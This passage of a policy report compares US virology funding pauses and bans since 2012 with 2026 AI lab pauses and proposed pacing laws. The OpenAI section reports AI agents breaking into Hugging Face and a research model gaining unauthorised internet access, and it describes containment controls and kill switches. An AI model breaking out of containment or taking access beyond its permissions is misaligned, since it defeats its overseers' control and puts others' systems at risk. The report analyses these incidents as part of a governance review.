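A private foundation would have to set up its own panel, and it could easily repeat NIH's mistakes. If its staff decide which investments to refer, they may leave out the ones they most want to make. Requiring the panel to review every frontier-lab investment above a certain size would avoid this. The foundation would keep the final decision but promise to publish the panel's advice, and to give its reasons if it goes against that advice.

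At the advisory board's 2016 meeting, Tyler John, an NIH bioethicist speaking for himself, suggested requiring researchers to get an independent risk assessment and include its cost in their project. Setting aside 1% of the foundation's investment would provide $400,000 for this. Gryphon's study cost $1.1 million, but it had to cover a whole field.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A popular lab might not hold a place in its funding round open for 90 days. The foundation could have the panel examine its general policy in advance, including its estimates of the replacement share, and leave only the details of the particular lab for later. If a lab will not wait even a few weeks because other investors are ready to pay, that suggests a high replacement share, so the foundation's money would add less risk but also bring less influence.

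### Rules for labs and rules for funders

Labs already have safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's policy of requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. These frameworks cover models a lab has built or is about to build, and by then investors have already supplied the money. The lab also usually judges its own compliance. A lab could follow its framework perfectly and still be a bad choice for a safety-motivated funder, because the money would speed up its rivals or would have done more good elsewhere.

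In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would apply to a lab no matter who had paid for it, so it would avoid the gap that private money leaves in the pathogen rules. But nobody would review the decision to fund the lab, only its models and training.

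The two kinds of review could still help each other. Mandatory assessments and outside tests would give the foundation's panel some of the evidence it lacks about a lab's safety record. If the government could stop a dangerous training run, extra money would also be less likely to lead to a dangerous capability sooner. But the panel would have to find out for itself how much of the $40 million other investors would have supplied.

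## Funding pauses and bans, and what they achieved

A halt stops a whole class of research, including projects that would have passed an individual review before funding. Virology has had four halts since 2012, one by the researchers and three by the US government. They are the best available evidence on how long such halts last, how much research they stop, and whether the work continues elsewhere.

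### The four halts in virology

| | Moratorium, 2012 | Funding pause, 2014 | Suspension, 2025 | Prohibition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outcry over airborne H5N1 | Accidents at federal laboratories | Executive order after COVID-19 | New policy required by that order |
| Scope | H5N1 transmission studies by the researchers who signed | New federal money for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federal support for such work on any infectious agent or toxin | Much the same, plus work that makes animals or plants more susceptible to an agent |
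| Exceptions | No formal process | Urgent need for public health or national security | NIH accepted no requests | None for banned work |
| Length | Planned 60 days, lasted about a year | Planned 12 months, lasted 38 | 19 months by early December 2026, and continuing | No end date |
| Exit condition | The researchers' own decision | A new federal policy | A new policy, agency guidance and a working review body | None, but officials must review the policy at least every four years |

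The 2012 moratorium is the only one that did not work through funding. The researchers themselves stopped, so it applied regardless of who funded them or which country they worked in. It gave officials a year to prepare, but the researchers alone decided when to end it. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that they resumed work in January 2013, before the US government released new rules for research on dangerous pathogens on 21 February.

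The federal halts could end only when officials had finished a new policy, and the people whose work had stopped could do little to hurry them. The 2014 pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, had opposed it but took some comfort at the time that it was "not open-ended".

### How the 2014 pause worked

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October 2014, allowing six months for the biosecurity board and the National Academies to give advice and another three months to turn the advice into policy. Each stage took about 19 months. The board adopted its recommendations in May 2016, and HHS issued its framework in December 2017.

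The pause covered new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. Researchers could still study natural viruses and run computer models. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project in writing if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

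Many researchers already had their money. A question-and-answer document from that November (U.S. Government, 2014) explained that affected work under contracts had stopped, while researchers on grants faced only a voluntary pause. A grant supports a project the researcher has proposed, so the funder usually has less control over it than over work it has ordered. Some researchers did not find the request very voluntary. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* reports that they described the letters they received from NIH as "cease-and-desist" letters.

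NIH first identified 18 projects and asked their lead scientists to determine whether the pause applied. Some of the affected work had little in common with the ferret experiments. Kanta Subbarao of NIH's infectious disease institute wanted to develop mice for testing MERS treatments, and to do so she needed a form of the virus that made mice ill. MERS was spreading at the time, and no such mice existed. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said she had been told by letter to stop projects that included tracking the flu viruses in circulation. The government had said it did not intend the pause to affect flu surveillance generally.

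Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports Collins telling reporters that the number of paused projects rose to 21 and that NIH later funded ten of them through case-by-case exemptions. That left 11 projects stopped until the pause ended. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*, a weaker source, says eight of these were on flu and three on MERS.

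The pause was probably too broad to begin with, since it ended up exempting almost half of the projects it had stopped. The exemptions were a sensible fix and the main reason the pause did less damage to ordinary virology than its first critics feared.

The pause may also have missed some risky work. In 2016, NIH staff flagged EcoHealth's proposed coronavirus experiments for a committee that decided what the pause covered. The committee and the grant's managers concluded that the pause did not cover the experiments, according to emails described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The decision depended on what officials expected the experiments to produce. Reliance on such expectations was also the weak point of the review system that followed.

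Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) repeats a more sweeping accusation from Vanity Fair, where an unnamed NIH official said that since the moratorium "everyone's gone wink-wink" and done the research anyway. One anonymous remark can't establish that evasion was common. It does raise the question of how many researchers redescribed their projects to stay outside the pause, which nobody has answered with data.

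### Safety gained and research lost

Nobody has measured how much the 2014 pause reduced the risk, but the accident estimates give a rough idea. If each of the 11 projects would otherwise have kept one laboratory busy with the riskiest kind of flu work for 38 months, the pause prevented about 35 laboratory-years of that work. The chance of it causing a pandemic would have been between 0.35% and 3.5% by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. By Fouchier's, the chance of an infection spreading to even one other person would have been less than one in 900 million.

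The higher range is probably too high, because some projects may have shared a laboratory and not all of them involved viruses as dangerous as the airborne H5N1 strains. If a laboratory does the same experiments three years later with the same precautions, the pause has only postponed the risk. The lasting benefit depends on how many projects never resumed and how many became safer.

Two bird flu projects resumed under added conditions after the HHS panel reviewed them in 2018. The fate of the other nine is unclear. Their researchers may have dropped them, redesigned them or found that the narrower 2017 definition no longer covered them.

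The pause pushed at least one leading team towards a safer method. Kawaoka said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his group had been studying the changes that adapt bird flu to mammals in a system without live virus, the sort of substitute Lipsitch and Galvani had recommended. But he planned to propose testing how the same changes affected the virus's ability to multiply once the pause ended, so he evidently did not think the safer method could answer every question.

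The harm done by pauses is just as hard to measure. In 2014, Kawaoka warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist then at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction to a very complex problem". When it ended, Duprex said that colleagues' experiments had been in limbo and that they had spent much of their time justifying their work. Lipsitch, by contrast, said that engineered viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". None of them offered a measurement of the pause's effect.

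The best survey of the field is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues trained a computer program to search a database of medical papers for studies that had made a pathogen more or less able to cause disease. They identified about 7,000 published between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. The most common international collaborations were between those two countries.

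These figures are often relevant to arguments about halts but cannot settle them. Schuerger and colleagues counted research on all pathogens, including work that weakened them, which was nearly twice as common as work that strengthened them. They looked only at papers in English and did not compare the years before and after October 2014. By their own estimate, their program found 80% of the relevant papers, and only 58% of the papers it picked out were relevant.

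In a proper before-and-after study, even a large change in the disputed research could also look like chance, because there were so few papers and only 11 projects were stopped. Only about 2% of the 7,000 papers involved infecting ferrets, or roughly 140 papers in more than 22 years, about six a year. A researcher would do better to follow each of the 21 projects and find out what the scientists did instead, who paid them, and whether anyone abroad did the experiment first.

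There is also no good evidence on whether the pause led young virologists to leave the field, move abroad or choose safer subjects. Schuerger and colleagues surveyed experts in 2022 about how the controversy had affected their work. Some complained of uninformed regulators and polarised bureaucracies, but only 14 people replied, about 4% of those invited.

### The suspension of 2025

The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. The executive order of May 2025 covered research that could make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous, if the result could have significant consequences for society. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere. The update also covered unfunded collaborations and allowed no exceptions.

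A broader definition without exceptions covered more projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were still on hold after the 2026 policy appeared, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic that prompted the order. Officials had also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen.

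In 2014, a project halted by the same kind of mistake could get an exemption. In 2025, a tuberculosis researcher whose project met the definition had to wait for the new policy, however worthwhile the project was. Allowing no exceptions prevents researchers from using their connections to avoid a halt, but it also makes a vague definition much more harmful.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 oversight policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the replacement took 441 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, called the delay "very disappointing". Opponents of the research complained that the suspension was too weak, while many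 of the projects it had stopped were not ones they had campaigned against.

Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts told *Science* that the order's wording was too vague and could curtail research with high potential benefits and little risk.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The July 2026 policy turned a temporary suspension into a standing ban on federal funding. It prohibits research on a biological agent if the work aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven results, which include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The prohibition applies only if the work could also cause serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

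The government used to do some of this work itself. According to 虎嗅网, a team led by an NIH scientist recreated the 1918 flu virus in research completed in 2012, and the new policy forbids such reconstructions. It also bans funding for creating "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. No one has made such a microbe, so this part of the ban stops a line of work before anyone depends on it.

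Research that only "could potentially" produce one of the seven results is permitted after independent review. ASM found the line between banned and potentially banned work ambiguous, and objected that the policy now labeled as "dangerous" some research that scientists had done under the existing safety rules. CIDRAP reported that HHS defended the policy by promising to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Both could be right, since a policy can protect vaccine development and still stop some of the basic research that vaccine developers later use.

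The US Government policy makes a large exception to the ban for purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents, unless the research involves an organisation or person on the government's list of foreign concerns. The ban applies once researchers plan to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as a decision to monitor AI in biology without prohibiting its use. An interagency group will follow developments.

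A computer model cannot infect anyone, which is a good argument for the exemption. But the exemption is based on the assumptions that building an agent is the dangerous step and that the funding ban can control it. A privately funded laboratory could build an agent from a design produced with federal money, and the ban would not stop it.

Officials still have only indirect power over private research. The government "strongly" encourages institutions with federal money to stop the privately funded work they have to report, but does not require it. Institutions without federal money face less pressure, though ignoring the policy may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding.

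In August 2026, Cobb reported in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the projects flagged in 2025 were still suspended. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they would remain suspended until agencies had published their guidance and set up the new review body.

The policy is dated 20 July, so the review body was due by 18 October and the guidance to research institutions by 17 November. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to produce their own rules. As of early December, there was no clear public sign that both conditions had been met or that the suspension had ended. The new policy has therefore changed very little so far for a tuberculosis project stopped in 2025.

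### OpenAI's two pauses

The pauses in AI in 2026 were much shorter, and OpenAI imposed them on itself. On 18 August, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

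OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current controls. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

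OpenAI's September pause, like the 2014 pause, followed a containment failure, but OpenAI's new controls address the kind of failure that led to the pause. In 2014, the government paused work on engineered viruses, although none of the federal accidents had involved one. That was a reasonable precaution, since the same mistakes with an engineered virus could be far worse, but it did little to fix the laboratories where the accidents had happened.

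Much of the difference in length comes from who decided when each pause could end. OpenAI decided what it had to fix and whether it had fixed it, so it could restart within days, and it had a strong commercial reason to do so. In virology, an outside authority controlled the restart and lost little by waiting.

Neither arrangement ensures that the work is safe when it resumes. In 2017, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said he would have liked to see the new review working as intended before the government lifted the pause. Officials had tied the end of the pause to adopting a policy, which is easy to verify, and not to evidence that the policy worked. OpenAI could have met a stricter standard by letting one of its outside assessors confirm the repairs before it restarted training.

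### Promises and proposals to slow down

Anthropic once promised to do more than OpenAI did. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement cited that decision against it in November, according to The Next Web. The company is not publicly known to have paused under the old promise, so dropping it did not end an existing pause, but it gave outsiders less reason to count on one in future.

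Two later proposals would not leave the decision to a single company. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The other is the 60-to-90-day wait in the law that Amodei outlined in November.

| | Trigger | Scope | Exceptions | Length | Exit condition |
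|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Followed the Hugging Face break-in | Some reinforcement learning | Other training | Two weeks | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI, September | A model gained internet access | Training and testing of its strongest models | Weaker models | 11 days | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic's dropped promise | Safeguards fall behind abilities | Anthropic's own models | Rival labs | Open-ended | Adequate safeguards |
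| *Pacing the Frontier* | Still to be agreed | Automated AI development | Still to be agreed | Still to be agreed | Still to be agreed |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model | Using it to build the next one | Other uses of the model | 60 to 90 days | The period ends |

The letter asks for the means to slow development, so most of the points in its row of the table are still undecided. The virology record is a good reason to settle them before a crisis. In 2014, officials announced the pause before working out which projects it covered, and later exempted almost half of the projects they had stopped.

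Amodei's proposed wait has the clearest exit condition in either table because it ends on a date. It could not stretch from 12 months to 38 without a new decision. But it would end on that date even if the tests had found a serious fault, unless the government used the separate power to block risky training that he also proposed.

The wait would matter more as AI development got faster. Suppose a lab produces a much stronger model once a year. Adding 60 to 90 days would make that cycle at most 16 to 25% longer. If AI assistance shortened the cycle to four months, the same wait would make it at most 50 to 75% longer. The true delay would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

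Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is reasonable for expensive testing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but less convincing for the wait, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models.

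### Whether the work just moves elsewhere

The most common objection to any halt is that someone else will do the work. This would make a halt harmful only if the work that moved became dangerous enough in its new place to outweigh the benefit of stopping the rest.

Suppose a halt stops ten equally risky projects and three of them reappear abroad. If the foreign laboratories are just as safe, the halt has removed 70% of the risk. If they are three times as likely to have an accident, it has removed only 10%. If they are four times as likely, the total risk is 20% higher than before. The effect depends on how many projects move and how much more likely accidents are abroad, and people who make the objection seldom estimate either.

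They also tend to treat three different acts as one. A funder can withdraw its money, a lab can stop on its own, or a government can order every lab under its authority to stop. To continue, the work would have to move in a different way in each case.

Very little of the disputed virology seems to have moved to other funders when the US paused its funding in 2014. Before the pause, NIH had approved bird flu proposals by Fouchier, which it then put on hold. When the pause ended more than three years later, he told reporters that he hoped to resubmit them. He worked in the Netherlands, outside US authority, and was one of the best-known flu researchers in the world. If even he was still waiting for American money, other funders were probably not eager to replace it.

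That is one researcher, and secret or unpublished work would not show up this way. China's share of the papers counted by Schuerger and colleagues shows that other countries have the skills to continue the work, but not that they took over any of it because of the pause. The relocation argument could also be stronger for tuberculosis than for airborne bird flu, since many more governments and charities have a reason to pay for tuberculosis research.

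A funder that withdraws money from a laboratory abroad also loses whatever control it had there. In Wuhan, that control was the condition on virus growth, though NIH and EcoHealth enforced it so poorly that losing it may have made little difference.

When a funder withdraws from an AI lab, the same engineers usually continue the work in the same place with another investor's money. The likeliest exceptions are labs that are short of money, as OpenAI was in 2017, or that could not start without their first backers.

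If one virology team had stopped alone, its competitors could have done the experiment and published it first. The flu researchers avoided this in 2012 by stopping together. They were few enough to sign a single letter, they knew one another, and they risked losing their funding or facing a government ban if they carried on. A moratorium among AI labs would start with a similarly small group, but its members would give up revenue as well as publications.

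When one lab pauses alone, how much it slows AI depends mostly on its lead. If the leading lab is three months ahead of the next and stops for two months, a dangerous capability arrives two months later than it would have. If it stops for a year, the second lab reaches the capability first, and the delay is only three months. A lab that is not in the lead causes no delay by stopping. This assumes that rivals neither speed up when they see a chance to take the lead nor slow down because they have less to copy.

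On these assumptions, OpenAI could pause for 11 days without much work moving elsewhere, because its engineers and customers had no time to leave. The repairs also made its own training safer, whatever its competitors did. The relocation argument applies much more strongly to an open-ended promise like Anthropic's. Once Anthropic's lead had gone, continuing to pause would have hurt Anthropic without delaying the frontier, although it would still have prevented accidents with its own models. That is a good reason to make such a promise conditional on what rivals do, but a weaker reason to drop it altogether, because a short pause by a lab with a lead can still delay the frontier.

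Virology has no example of a national rule that binds everyone, because the American ban covers only federal money. Schuerger and colleagues note that Florida has banned gain-of-function research by state law. A Florida laboratory could avoid the law by moving to a neighbouring state, but there is no good evidence on whether any has. A national law would be harder to avoid, since a scientist would have to find a job, a high-containment laboratory and a willing funder in another country. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the moratorium should extend to private money.

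In AI, a binding American rule would achieve more than any lab's own pause, since it would stop other American labs from overtaking the one that paused. The work could then move only to labs outside the rule. Researchers can change countries fairly easily, but a frontier lab also needs data centres, electricity and very large numbers of chips, which take longer to move than a 60-to-90-day pause would last.

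Existing foreign labs are the greater problem. If the strongest of them is six months behind and the American labs lose 75 days with each new generation, the American lead disappears during the third. It would shrink more slowly if the foreign labs relied on copying American models, because they would then have to wait too. A rule of this kind can therefore delay the frontier by several months on its own, but it can keep slowing the frontier after that only if foreign governments adopt something similar.
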